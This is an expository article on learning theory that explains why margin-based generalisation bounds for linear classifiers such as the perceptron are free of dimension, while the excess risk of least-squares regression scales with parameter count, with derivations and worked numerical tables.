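# Why generalisation bounds for classifiers can be dimension-free while estimation error scales with parameter count

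## The two results and what each one measures

A linear predictor multiplies each of d numerical features by a weight and adds up the products. It uses the total to make a prediction, such as the size of a tumour from a patient's measurements or which of two digits a scanned image shows. Two classical theorems describe how well such a predictor does on new data after its weights are fitted to n examples. The theorem for classification, where the prediction is one of two labels, does not contain d. In the theorem for regression, where the prediction is a number, the error that fitting adds is close to d/n times the noise variance, as long as d is well below n.

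Suppose that no feature vector is longer than R, and that a flat boundary separates the two classes with a clearance of γ on each side, where R/γ = 10. After training on n = 10,000 examples, the perceptron, a classification algorithm from the 1950s, has an expected error of at most about 1% on new examples, whether each example has fifty features or fifty million. An ordinary least squares regression fitted to 10,000 examples with d = 5,000 features and noise of variance 1 has an expected squared error on new data that exceeds that of the best linear predictor by about 1. This excess about equals the noise variance, so the error is about twice what it would be with the right weights.

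Only d varies in the table below, with n fixed at 10,000, R/γ at 10 and the noise variance at 1. The least-squares column assumes Gaussian features.

| Parameters d | Perceptron: upper bound on expected error rate | Least squares: expected excess squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 9,000 | 1% | 9.0 |
| 20,000 | 1% | no finite worst case |

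Both columns are correct, and both concern a list of d weights fitted to 10,000 examples. But holding R/γ at 10 while d grows from 100 to 20,000 is an assumption about the data, and in many problems a strong one.

### Terms

The data are n pairs (x, y) drawn independently from one unknown distribution, where x is a list of d features. A predictor with weight vector w computes ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The prediction is this sum in regression and the sign of the sum in classification, where each label y is +1 or −1.

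A loss is a score for a single prediction. The squared loss is (y − ⟨w, x⟩)², and the 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The training error is the average loss over the n training examples, and the test error is the expected loss on a fresh draw. Some of the test error may come from noise that no predictor can remove, so regression theory mostly works with the excess risk, which is the test error of the fitted predictor minus that of the best predictor in the class, here the class of linear predictors. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error.

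The norm of w is its length, √(w₁² + … + w_d²), and a limit B on that length is a norm constraint. The points where ⟨w, x⟩ = 0 form a hyperplane, the decision boundary. If w has length one, then y⟨w, x⟩ is the signed distance of x from this boundary, positive when x lies on the correct side. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, define this distance as the margin of the point. The margin γ of a dataset is the smallest margin of any of its points, using the unit vector w that makes this minimum largest. The definition fixes the length of w because doubling w would otherwise double every margin without moving the boundary. If w can instead have any length but must satisfy y⟨w, x⟩ ≥ 1 on every training point, the shortest such w has length 1/γ. A wide margin is therefore equivalent to a short weight vector under this requirement, and setting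 B = 1/γ turns a bound stated with B into one stated with γ.

A model is overparameterised when it has more parameters than training samples. A linear predictor can then usually fit every training response exactly, including the noise.

### The two theorems

The perceptron starts from w = 0 and goes through the examples one at a time. Whenever it misclassifies one, it adds yx to w. It repeats this until it gets through all the examples without a mistake. Vapnik and Chervonenkis published a guarantee for the result in 1974, which Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm*, restate. If the examples are independent draws and always separable with a positive margin, the final perceptron misclassifies a new example with probability at most

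E[min(k, (R/γ)²)] / (n + 1).

Here k is the number of examples on which the algorithm ever makes a mistake when it runs on n + 1 draws, and R and γ are the radius and margin of those k examples. Using the radius and margin of the whole dataset can only make the bound larger. With R/γ = 10, the bound is 100/10,001, which is the 1% in the table.

Like the perceptron, the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points, has a dimension-free bound. In *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, Raginsky and Recht (2026) bound its expected error by R²B²/n and say that this matches the best lower bound for the problem. No bound that uses only R, B and n can therefore improve on it by more than a constant factor.

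For regression, suppose that y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + ε, where w\* is the true weight vector and the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². Ordinary least squares picks the w with the smallest squared training error and puts no constraint on it. With Gaussian features its expected excess risk is exactly

σ²d / (n − d − 1),

a classical formula that Mourtada (2020), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, sets beside a lower bound of his own. Whatever the distribution of the features and whatever the method of estimation, the expected excess risk for the least favourable w\* is at least σ²d/(n − d + 1). In the opening example the formula gives 1.0002 and the lower bound 0.9998. Neither a cleverer algorithm nor a kinder distribution of features would help noticeably, as long as w\* may be any vector at all. When n < d the worst case is infinite for every estimator.

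### Four differences

1. The losses differ. The perceptron's 1% is a probability. The excess risk of 1 is in squared units of y, and only the comparison with σ² shows whether it is large. If the right answer is +1, the outputs 0.1 and 40 are equally good under the 0-1 loss, since both have the right sign. Under the squared loss they cost 0.81 and 1,521. The choice can decide whether a fitted model counts as a success: Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, identify settings where a single fitted weight vector classifies new points well while its squared error is hardly better than that of a predictor that ignores the features.

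2. The assumptions differ. The margin theorem covers only data that some hyperplane separates with room to spare. Mourtada's worst case ranges over every w\* in d dimensions, of any length. This difference probably matters more than the one between labels and numbers, because d comes back into classification as soon as the margin goes. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) makes the comparison through the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For separating hyperplanes in general it is d + 1, while its margin-based counterpart has a bound free of d. Regression moves the other way under a restriction on the weights. If the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1 and the features have a normalised size, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) gives least squares under that same constraint an error of order σ√(log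 d / n), in which d survives only inside a logarithm.

3. The logical forms differ. The margin theorem is an upper bound, useful if the data turn out favourable. If R/γ is 200 instead of 10, the bound in the opening example exceeds 1 and the true error could be anything. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020) describes a classification problem where this happens: with few samples per parameter the hard-margin bound stays at a useless constant, and with many it gets worse as samples accumulate. The least-squares formula, by contrast, is the actual expected error under Gaussian features, and Mourtada's companion result is a floor. There is a further wrinkle on the classification side. The 1% is an average over possible datasets, whereas a person with one dataset sees one margin. For a guarantee that holds with high probability at whatever margin the training data show,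 the main term in Larsen and Schalburg is (R/γ)²/n times a logarithm. In the example this comes to about 0.056, before an unspecified constant.

4. The sensitivity to scale differs. Suppose R = 10 and γ = 1, and one feature that the separating vector ignores is a length of up to one metre. Record it in millimetres and R jumps to about 1,000. The separating vector still has a margin of 1, so the bound computed from it goes from 1% to 100, which is useless for a probability. Least squares does not change at all, since the fitted weight shrinks by a factor of 1,000 and every prediction stays where it was. Mourtada notes that this holds for the minimax risk under any invertible linear map of the features. Multiplying all features by one common factor is harmless to R/γ, but not to every version of the theorem. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) analyses a perceptron that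 also updates on correct points with y⟨w, x⟩ below 1, and its bound has 2 + R² in place of R². That gives 1.02% for R = 10 and γ = 1, and 3% for the same data in units ten times larger.

### Prediction error, parameter error and the generalisation gap

"Generalization error" has two common meanings, and a bound on one is not automatically a bound on the other. Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, use the term for the test error. Raginsky and Recht use it for the difference between performance on new data and performance on the training data.

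In the least-squares example with d = 5,000, the training error averages 0.5 because the fit absorbs half of the noise. The best linear predictor has a test error of 1, all of it from noise, and the fitted predictor has a test error of about 2, so the excess risk is about 1 and the generalisation gap about 1.5. For the perceptron on separable data, the training error and the error of the best linear classifier are both zero, so the test error, excess risk and generalisation gap are equal. This may be why people discussing margins switch so easily from one quantity to another. In general, a small gap is not evidence of a good predictor, since a predictor that ignores the data has an expected gap of zero.

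*High-Dimensional Statistics* distinguishes two versions of prediction error. In random design, the predictor is evaluated on new feature vectors, while in fixed design it only has to recover the noiseless responses at the n feature vectors already in the sample. The expected excess risk of least squares in fixed design is σ²d/n, which is 0.5 in the example. In random design, the excess risk in the example is twice as large.

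Parameter error is the squared distance between the fitted weights and w\*. It can be large even when the predictions are accurate. If two features are exact copies of each other, the weight pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) all give the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Near-copies cause a milder version of this problem. When d ≤ n and no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, *High-Dimensional Statistics* bounds the parameter error of least squares by the fixed-design prediction error divided by the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, where X is the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors. This eigenvalue measures how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least. If it is 0.001, a prediction error of 0.01 is compatible with a parameter error of 10.

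The two errors are equal when the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and unit variance. The excess risk is (ŵ − w\*)ᵀΣ(ŵ − w\*), where ŵ is the vector of fitted weights, w\* is the vector of true weights and Σ is the covariance of the features, which is the identity in this case. When d exceeds n, the data leave some directions unobserved. *On the robustness of the minimum ℓ₂ interpolator* (2020) treats a general bound on the parameter error as impossible in that case without structural assumptions such as sparsity (most true weights being zero), and studies prediction error instead. In classification, parameter error hardly makes sense without a convention for the length of the weight vector, since w and 2w assign the same label to every point.

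### Why the parameter count came into question

For least squares with d below n, counting parameters works well, and statisticians built model-selection rules on it. A standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman warned that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly", a line that Muthukumar and colleagues quote as the conventional view. Experiments in the mid-2010s then showed that neural networks with far more parameters than training examples could fit their data perfectly and still predict well, in some cases even when the training labels were noisy. Parameter count alone cannot determine such a model's error, and Dar and colleagues consider it an open question what should replace it. They do not count the pretraining of large language models as a standard case, because those models often pass over their data only once or a few times and need not fit it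 closely.

Researchers soon found the same behaviour in much simpler models, including linear regression with more features (d) than samples (n). The classical least-squares formula applies only when d is less than n − 1, and its denominator, n − d − 1, shrinks towards zero as d approaches that limit.

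## Why least squares pays for every parameter

As d grows, the numerator of σ²d/(n − d − 1) increases and the denominator shrinks, for separate reasons. The numerator is easiest to explain in fixed design, which involves no new feature vectors.

### The fit as a projection

Stack the n responses into a vector y and the n noise terms into a vector ε, so that y = Xw\* + ε. The noise terms are independent, and no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. For any weight vector w, the vector of predictions Xw is a combination of the d columns of X. These combinations fill a d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space. Least squares picks the point of this subspace closest to y, which is the orthogonal projection of y onto it. The fitted predictions are therefore Hy, with

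H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The noiseless responses Xw\* lie in the subspace, so the projection leaves them unchanged, and Hy = Xw\* + Hε. The error at the sample points is therefore Hε, the component of the noise in the subspace, and does not depend on the true weights.

To find the size of Hε, we can choose n perpendicular axes so that the first d span the subspace. The noise has variance σ² along any axis. The projection keeps the first d coordinates of the noise and discards the other n − d, so the expected squared length of Hε is σ²d. Averaged over the n sample points, this is σ²d/n, so each of the d directions contributes σ²/n. The total σ²d also follows from E[εᵀHε] = σ² tr(H), because the trace of a projection (the sum of its diagonal entries) is the dimension of the subspace.

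The training error comes from the n − d discarded coordinates and averages σ²(1 − d/n). On fresh responses at the same feature vectors, the average error would be σ²(1 + d/n). The difference is 2σ²d/n, and Mallows's Cp, a classical rule for choosing between models, adds an estimate of it to the training error.

For example, if n people are split into d equal groups and each group has its own 0/1 feature, least squares predicts the average response of each group. Each average uses n/d people, so its variance is σ²/(n/d) = σ²d/n. Adding groups raises this variance because it leaves fewer people in each one. In most regressions the features overlap, so data points can't be assigned to individual parameters, but the average variance of the fitted values is still σ²d/n.

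The derivation does not depend on whether a feature is useful. A feature whose true weight is zero still adds a dimension to the subspace, and the fit picks up the noise along that dimension. With n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, adding 90 irrelevant features to 10 relevant ones raises the fixed-design error from 0.01 to 0.1.

### New feature vectors

In random design the excess risk depends on the error in the weights, ŵ − w\* = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε, which for a given X has covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. Averaged over the noise, the excess risk is

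σ² tr(Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹) = (σ²/n) tr(ΣΣ̂⁻¹),

where Σ̂ = XᵀX/n is the sample covariance. If Σ̂ were equal to Σ, the trace would be d and the answer would again be σ²d/n. In a real sample the two differ, and the difference makes things worse on average, because the inverse grows more when Σ̂ is too small than it falls when Σ̂ is too large. Suppose that the sample variance along some direction is 0.5 times the true variance in half of all samples and 1.5 times in the other half. It is right on average, but its inverse averages 1.33 times the correct value.

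For Gaussian features, the average is exactly σ²d/(n − d − 1) when n > d + 1. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) derives this from the fact that XᵀX has a Wishart distribution, so (XᵀX)⁻¹ has mean Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1). Multiplying this mean by σ²Σ and taking the trace gives the result.

We can derive this denominator by considering one weight at a time, assuming uncorrelated features with unit variance. Least squares estimates a feature's weight using only the part of its column that the other d − 1 columns cannot reproduce. That part lies in a space of n − d + 1 dimensions, so its squared length S averages n − d + 1. The variance of the fitted weight is σ²/S. If S always equalled its average, the variances of the d weights would add up to σ²d/(n − d + 1). But S varies from sample to sample, which raises the average of 1/S to 1/(n − d − 1) for Gaussian features.

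The table uses n = 1,000 and σ² = 1. Its last column is Mourtada's lower bound, σ²d/(n − d + 1), which equals the excess risk when S is constant.

| Parameters d | Fixed design | Random design, Gaussian features | Lower bound, any feature distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 500 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 900 | 0.900 | 9.09 | 8.91 |
| 990 | 0.990 | 110 | 90 |
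| 999 | 0.999 | infinite | 500 |

For small d, each parameter adds about 0.001 to the estimation error in either design. In random design, each extra parameter between d = 500 and d = 900 adds about 0.02 on average, twenty times as much.

Adding a feature can still lower the error if its true weight is large enough. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2020) analyses a model that fits d features to n data points and leaves the others out. When the features are independent standard Gaussians, the omitted ones act as extra noise. If s is the variance of the real noise plus the contribution of the omitted features, the expected squared error on new data is s(n − 1)/(n − d − 1). Adding a feature with true weight b therefore lowers the error only if b² is greater than s/(n − d − 1). With n = 1,000 and s = 1, the size of the weight must exceed 0.032 if the model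 already has 10 features, and 0.10 if it has 900. *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?* (Breiman and Freedman, 1983) is the classical source for this calculation, and concludes that the best number of features is a small fraction of the number of data points.

### The blow-up near d = n

The fixed-design column of the table never exceeds 1, while the random-design columns grow very large because of the eigenvalues of the sample covariance Σ̂. If we rescale the features so that Σ is the identity, the population variance is 1 along every direction. The trace of Σ̂⁻¹ is then the sum of 1/λ over the d eigenvalues λ of Σ̂, each of which is the sample variance along one direction. With n = 1,000 and d = 10, these sample variances stay roughly between 0.8 and 1.2. With d = 900, the Marchenko–Pastur law of random matrix theory puts them between about 0.0026 and 3.8.

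With 900 features and 1,000 data points, some combination of the features hardly varies in the sample, although it varies as much as any other in the population. The data therefore contain very little information about the weight along that direction. If the sample variance along it is λ, the estimated weight has error variance σ²/(nλ). With σ² = 1, this is about 0.38 for λ = 0.0026, compared with 0.001 for λ = 1. In fixed design, the test points are the training points, so they also have variance λ along the direction, and the error in the weight adds only λ × σ²/(nλ) = σ²/n to the expected squared prediction error. New points have variance 1 along it, so the same error adds the full σ²/(nλ).

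Belkin and colleagues find that the expected error is infinite for d = n − 1 and d = n, because it depends on an inverse Wishart matrix that has no finite mean. A single Gaussian sample with d = n still gives a finite error with probability one. The average diverges because samples whose smallest eigenvalue is very close to zero occur too often.

### Could another method do better?

Another method can beat least squares for a particular w\*. For example, a rule that always predicts zero has no excess risk if w\* is zero. The usual way to rule out such lucky guesses is to compare methods by their worst case, the largest expected excess risk over all possible w\*. The smallest worst-case value over all methods is the minimax risk, and a method that achieves it is minimax.

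Mourtada proves that ordinary least squares is exactly minimax when n ≥ d, for every noise level and every feature distribution that assigns probability zero to each hyperplane through the origin. The minimax risk is then (σ²/n) E[tr(ΣΣ̂⁻¹)], which is the risk of least squares. Knowing the feature distribution and the noise variance would not make a lower worst-case risk possible. Independent Gaussian noise is as hard as any noise with the same variance.

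The lower bound for all feature distributions comes from leverage scores, which are the diagonal entries of the projection H. The leverage h of a data point is how much its fitted value changes when its own response increases by 1. If h = 0, the response has no effect on the point's own fitted value, and if h = 1, the fit passes through the point whatever the response is. The scores add up to tr(H) = d, the number of parameters, so the average leverage is d divided by the number of points.

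Mourtada adds the new feature vector to the n old ones and shows that the minimax risk is

σ² E[h/(1 − h)],

where h is the leverage of the new point among all n + 1. Since all n + 1 points come from the same distribution, the expected leverage is d/(n + 1). The function h/(1 − h) curves upwards, so its average is at least its value at the average leverage:

[d/(n + 1)] / [1 − d/(n + 1)] = d/(n − d + 1).

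The argument's only assumption about the features is that they are independent draws from one distribution. It also shows that the easiest distributions are those where all points have about the same leverage. If every point has leverage h = 0.5, the average of h/(1 − h) is 1. If half the points have h = 0.2 and half have h = 0.8, the average is 2.125, because the fit then depends on fewer points. Gaussian features are close to the ideal because, after rescaling, their vectors point in uniformly random directions and have nearly equal lengths in high dimension. The Gaussian column of the table therefore stays near the lower bound until d is almost n.

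Even a simple yes/no feature can violate the condition about hyperplanes. If a feature coded as 1 or 0 is 0 for half the population, then with probability 2⁻ⁿ it is 0 for everyone in the sample, and the sample contains no information about its weight. Since that weight could be arbitrarily large, the minimax expected risk is infinite for every n, even though such a sample is practically impossible at n = 1,000.

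The infinity here is an artefact of taking expectations. *Minimax Linear Regression under the Quantile Risk* (El Hanchi, Maddison and Erdogdu, 2024) replaces the expected excess risk with the level that the excess risk exceeds with probability at most δ. This quantile risk is infinite only for values of δ that become exponentially small as n grows. Least squares remains exactly minimax under Gaussian noise. When the features have fourth moments and n is large enough, the minimax level is of order σ²(d + log(1/δ))/n. The d in the error of least squares therefore does not come from a few rare samples that inflate the average.

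The error of least squares scales with parameter count even when the linear model is false. If the relationship between features and response is curved, the residuals of the best linear predictor contain the curvature as well as the noise. Mourtada shows that, under moment and regularity conditions on the features, the worst-case excess risk is still σ²d/n to leading order when d is much smaller than n, where σ² is a bound on the mean square of those residuals at every x.

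### Small directions and parameter error

The units of the features do not affect the predictions of least squares, because an invertible linear change of the features leaves the set of available linear predictors unchanged. Directions in which the data barely vary therefore add as much to the estimation error as directions in which they vary a lot.

Suppose the features have standard deviation s along some direction. With d well below n, the fitted weight's error in that direction has variance about σ²/(ns²). Predicting at a new point multiplies this by s² on average, which leaves σ²/n. For n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, the typical error of the weight is about 0.03 if s = 1 and about 32 if s = 0.001, but either direction adds about 0.001 to the excess risk. A direction with s = 0.001 can matter for the response only if its true weight is very large. Least squares allows for such a weight, whereas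 ridge regression penalises long weight vectors and would pull the estimate towards zero.

Parameter error behaves differently, because no factor of s² cancels the large errors. For Gaussian features with mean zero, Mourtada gives the minimax value as

σ² tr(Σ⁻¹)/(n − d − 1),

and least squares attains this too. With ten uncorrelated features of unit variance and n = 1,000, the expected parameter error is 10/989, or 0.010, the same as the excess risk. Shrink the standard deviation of one feature to 0.001 and tr(Σ⁻¹) goes from 10 to about a million. The parameter error becomes about 1,011, and the excess risk is still 0.010. Someone who wants to interpret the weights should worry about this, and someone who only wants predictions need not.

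### The premise that the weights may be anything

The premise that w\* may be any vector enters Mourtada's proof of the lower bound at an identifiable point.

A worst case over all w\* is at least as bad as an average over randomly chosen w\*. So let each true weight be an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ²/(λn), for some λ > 0. For this random choice the best possible method is ridge regression with penalty λ, and its average excess risk is

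(σ²/n) E[tr((Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ)].

No method can have a smaller worst case than this, whatever the value of λ. The expression is below the risk of least squares for every positive λ, and rises to meet it only as λ goes to zero. In that limit the variance of the true weights goes to infinity. The proof can take the limit because the class contains weight vectors of every length. Under a norm constraint B it could not. (If d exceeds n, some direction is missing from the sample, and the same limit sends the bound to infinity.)

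An example shows how much the bound depends on the premise. If n = 1,000, d = 10, σ² = 1 and the features are uncorrelated with unit variance, then Σ̂ is close to the identity and the bound is about 0.01/(1 + λ). The average squared length of w\* is 0.01/λ.

- At λ = 0.01, w\* has an average squared length of 1 and the bound is 0.0099. This is 1% below the least-squares value, so weights of quite ordinary size are enough to make d/n unavoidable.
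- At λ = 1, the average squared length is 0.01 and the bound is 0.005. The features now explain so little of the response that ignoring them altogether costs 0.01, no more than least squares does.

The premise is therefore stronger than necessary to show only that the error grows like d/n. Mourtada credits Tsybakov with a bound of that order in 2003 for bounded responses, which implicitly limit w\*. The lower bound requires that w\* can be large, relative to the noise in its estimate, along all d directions.

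Ayme and Loureiro (2025), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality for linear rules*, restrict w\* by drawing it at random from an ellipsoid, which can be wide in some directions and narrow in others. Their lower bound on the average excess risk covers all methods whose predictions are linear in the training responses, and it replaces d with a sum over directions. When the axes of the ellipsoid line up with those of Σ, a direction that contributes a variance of τ to the response counts as τ/(τ + σ²/n) of a parameter. At n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, a direction that contributes 0.1 counts as 0.99 of a parameter, and one that contributes 0.00001 counts as 0.01.

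## Why a margin bound contains no dimension

The lower bound for least squares relies on true weights that can be large along all d directions. A margin γ rules this out, because it is equivalent to a separating weight vector of length 1/γ, regardless of the number of features. The perceptron's guarantee follows from this and from the limit R on the length of the feature vectors. Its proof uses only lengths and inner products.

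### The mistake bound

Block and Novikoff found the proof in the early 1960s, and Freund and Schapire repeat it. Suppose that a unit vector u satisfies y⟨u, x⟩ ≥ γ for every example and that no x is longer than R. Each mistake adds yx to w and raises the alignment of w with u by at least γ:

⟨w + yx, u⟩ = ⟨w, u⟩ + y⟨x, u⟩ ≥ ⟨w, u⟩ + γ.

It raises the squared length of w by at most R²:

‖w + yx‖² = ‖w‖² + 2y⟨w, x⟩ + ‖x‖² ≤ ‖w‖² + R².

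The middle term cannot be positive, because the perceptron updates only when y⟨w, x⟩ ≤ 0. Since w starts at 0, the alignment after k mistakes is at least kγ and the length at most √k R. Since u has length one, the alignment cannot exceed the length of w, so

kγ ≤ ⟨w, u⟩ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ √k R, and therefore k ≤ (R/γ)².

With R = 10 and γ = 1, the alignment after 100 mistakes is at least 100 and the length is at most 100. A 101st mistake is impossible because the alignment would have to be at least 101 while the vector's length could be no more than 100.5. This limit of 100 mistakes holds for any sequence of examples, including repeated passes through the same data.

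Some datasets reach the limit, such as 100 perpendicular feature vectors of length 10 with any labels. The best separator has a margin of 1, so R/γ = 10 and the limit is (R/γ)² = 100 mistakes. On the first pass, the perceptron's weight vector w is a signed sum of the earlier points, and each new point x is perpendicular to it. This gives ⟨w, x⟩ = 0, which counts as a mistake, so the perceptron makes exactly 100 mistakes. The example needs 100 dimensions, but adding millions more would not add a mistake.

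In *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, Mohri and Rostamizadeh shorten the proof to one chain of inequalities, which shows that kγ is at most the square root of the sum of ‖x‖² over the k mistakes. The bound therefore depends on the lengths of all the misclassified points, not just on the largest length R. If γ = 1, one outlier has length 100 and all other points have length 10, then (R/γ)² is 10,000. But the perceptron can misclassify the outlier only once in a single pass, so the chain limits the total to 161 mistakes.

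The proof requires a separating vector, so for data without one, Freund and Schapire add dimensions to create one. Each example gets a private feature that is zero for all other examples, and the separator's weight on that feature makes up whatever margin the example lacks. The enlarged data are separable in d + n dimensions. In a single pass the perceptron predicts as before, because the weight on a private feature is still zero when its example arrives. If D² is the sum of the squared shortfalls max(0, γ − y⟨u, x⟩), the number of mistakes is at most ((R + D)/γ)². A bound that grew with dimension would have been looser because of the n extra dimensions.

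Suppose R = 10, γ = 1, and 50 points lie on the wrong side of the boundary at distance 1. Each has a shortfall of 2, so D is 14.1 and the limit is 583 mistakes. A variant by Mohri and Rostamizadeh adds the shortfalls without squaring them and gives a limit of 400. Squaring gives the lower limit when the shortfalls are smaller than γ.

### From mistakes to test error

*Lecture 14* (Rakhlin, 2018) uses a leave-one-out argument to turn a limit on mistakes during training into a bound on the test error. We draw n + 1 examples, run the perceptron on n of them until it makes no more mistakes, and test it on the one left out. Because all the examples come from the same distribution, the expected test error equals the expected share of failures when each of the n + 1 examples is left out in turn.

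Now run the perceptron on all n + 1 examples. It makes mistakes on at most (R/γ)² of them. If an example never caused a mistake, it never changed w, so the run without it has the same updates and ends with the same vector. That vector classifies the example correctly. Only the examples that caused mistakes can fail as test cases, and the expected test error is at most

E[(R/γ)²]/(n + 1).

This gives the 1% in the opening example, where R/γ = 10 and n = 10,000. The final vector depends on at most 100 of the 10,000 examples, and the bound depends on the number of those examples rather than the number of weights. Rakhlin remarks that d could be infinite.

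*Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) proves a bound of the same order that holds with high probability instead of on average, and the proof also uses the fact that a small number of examples determine the classifier. Suppose the perceptron makes mistakes on 100 of 10,000 examples, and the sample is split into 200 blocks of 50. Those 100 examples lie in at most 100 blocks, so some choice of 100 blocks contains them all. Training on the 5,000 examples in those blocks would give the same vector, and the other 5,000 serve as a fresh test set on which the vector makes no errors.

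A vector with true error rate ε passes such a test with probability at most e^(−5,000ε). The right choice of blocks depends on the data, so the argument has to cover every choice, and there are fewer than 4¹⁰⁰ of them. The chance that at least one choice produces a misleading pass is below 5% once ε reaches (100 ln 4 + ln 20)/5,000, or 2.8%. The theorem gives 3.1% because it also allows for the number 100 not being known in advance. Older arguments covered every choice of 100 examples out of 10,000. There are about e⁵⁵⁷ of those, compared with fewer than e¹³⁹ choices of blocks, so the older bounds contain an extra logarithm of n.

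The same 3.1% applies to the maximum-margin classifier. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had shown that it has at most (R/γ)² essential training points, meaning points whose removal would move the boundary.

### The Rademacher complexity of short weight vectors

These arguments apply to particular algorithms, but uniform convergence gives a guarantee for any method that returns a short weight vector. Uniform convergence means that training and test error are close for every predictor in a class at once. The usual tool for proving it is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random signs. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent and equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half each. For weight vectors w of length at most B, the complexity is the expected maximum of (1/n) Σ σᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ over these vectors. We can bound it in four steps.

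1. The inner product is linear, so Σ σᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ = ⟨w, s⟩ with s = Σ σᵢxᵢ.

2. The largest value of ⟨w, s⟩ over all w of length at most B is B‖s‖, and the best w points along s. A cruder proof would lay a grid over the ball of weight vectors and check each grid point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, and its logarithm would put a factor of d into the bound. The exact maximum of a linear function over a ball makes the grid unnecessary.

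3. The average of a length is at most the square root of the average squared length, so E‖s‖ ≤ √(E‖s‖²).

4. Expanding the square gives E‖s‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ E[σᵢσⱼ]⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩. The terms with i ≠ j average to zero because the signs are independent, which leaves Σ‖xᵢ‖² ≤ nR². The vector s has d coordinates, and each adds to ‖s‖². But the coordinates of any one xᵢ have squares that sum to at most R², so spreading that total over more coordinates does not increase it.

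The complexity is therefore at most B√(nR²)/n, or

BR/√n.

If we limit the size of the predictions instead of the length of w, the bound depends on d again. Suppose w can be any vector whose squared predictions average at most 1 on the sample. The prediction vectors Xw then fill a ball of radius √n in the d-dimensional subspace onto which least squares projects. Their largest correlation with the signs is ‖Hσ‖/√n, where H is the least-squares projection matrix and σ is the vector of signs. Random signs have variance 1, so E‖Hσ‖² = d, just as the expected squared length of projected noise was d times the noise variance. The complexity is therefore at most √(d/n), which is 0.71 for d = 5,000 and n = 10,000. A limit on predictions lets w use all d directions equally to fit the signs, whereas a limit on ‖w‖ makes directions in which the data barely vary almost useless for this purpose.

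### The ramp loss

The 0-1 loss does not fit directly into this calculation. Since the length of w has no effect on the predicted labels, limiting it does not limit which labels w can produce. Sutherland (2025), in *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, gets around this with a loss that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the margin grows. For a unit vector w and a point with margin z = y⟨w, x⟩, this ramp loss is

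- 1 if z ≤ 0,
- 1 − z/γ if z lies between 0 and γ,
- 0 if z ≥ γ.

The ramp loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so its expected value is at least the test error. It is also at most 1 on points with margin γ or less and zero on all other points, so its training average is at most L, the fraction of training points with margin γ or less.

The slope of the ramp is at most 1/γ, so changing a prediction by t changes the loss by at most t/γ. A result known as the contraction lemma turns this into a factor: applying the ramp multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 1/γ. With B = 1 the complexity of the losses is at most R/(γ√n). The expected largest gap between test and training averages is at most twice the complexity, and a further term covers the luck of the draw. With probability at least 1 − δ, every unit vector w satisfies

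test error ≤ L + 2R/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

At R/γ = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last two terms are 0.20 and 0.012. If 2% of the training points fall short of the margin, the bound on the test error is about 23%.

This version requires fixing γ before seeing the data, when nobody yet knows how wide a margin the data allow. Sutherland therefore applies the bound to a sequence of margins, each half the previous one, and divides δ among them. Any margin found later is within a factor of two of one in the sequence. This adjustment doubles the main term to 0.40 in the example and adds about 0.01 to the rest of the bound.

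### Two rates

Even if every training point has margin at least γ, the ramp-loss bound is 21%, whereas Hanneke and Kontorovich's bound is 3.1%. The ratio between the two grows with n, because the ramp-loss bound shrinks like 1/(γ√n) and theirs like 1/(γ²n).

If a single classifier, chosen before seeing the data, makes no errors on 10,000 examples, its true error rate is probably below 0.03%, since a rate of 0.03% would produce at least one error in 95% of samples. If it misclassifies 10% of them, the standard deviation of that figure is √(0.1 × 0.9/10,000) = 0.3%, ten times as large. An observed error rate of zero therefore gives a much more precise estimate of the true rate than one in the middle of the range. Covering all weight vectors with margin γ, instead of one classifier, in effect replaces 1/n by (R/γ)²/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The uncertainty is then about (R/γ)²/n when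 every point has margin γ, and up to R/(γ√n) when a sizeable share does not.

| Samples n, with R/γ = 10 | Every point has the margin: (R/γ)²/n | Many points do not: R/(γ√n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 40,000 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

A better proof could not remove the slower rate. *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) shows that every learning algorithm does badly on some distribution. On that distribution, some unit vector leaves less than a share τ of the training points short of the margin, but with probability at least 1/100 the algorithm's test error exceeds τ by a constant times (R/γ)²/n + √(τ(R/γ)²/n).

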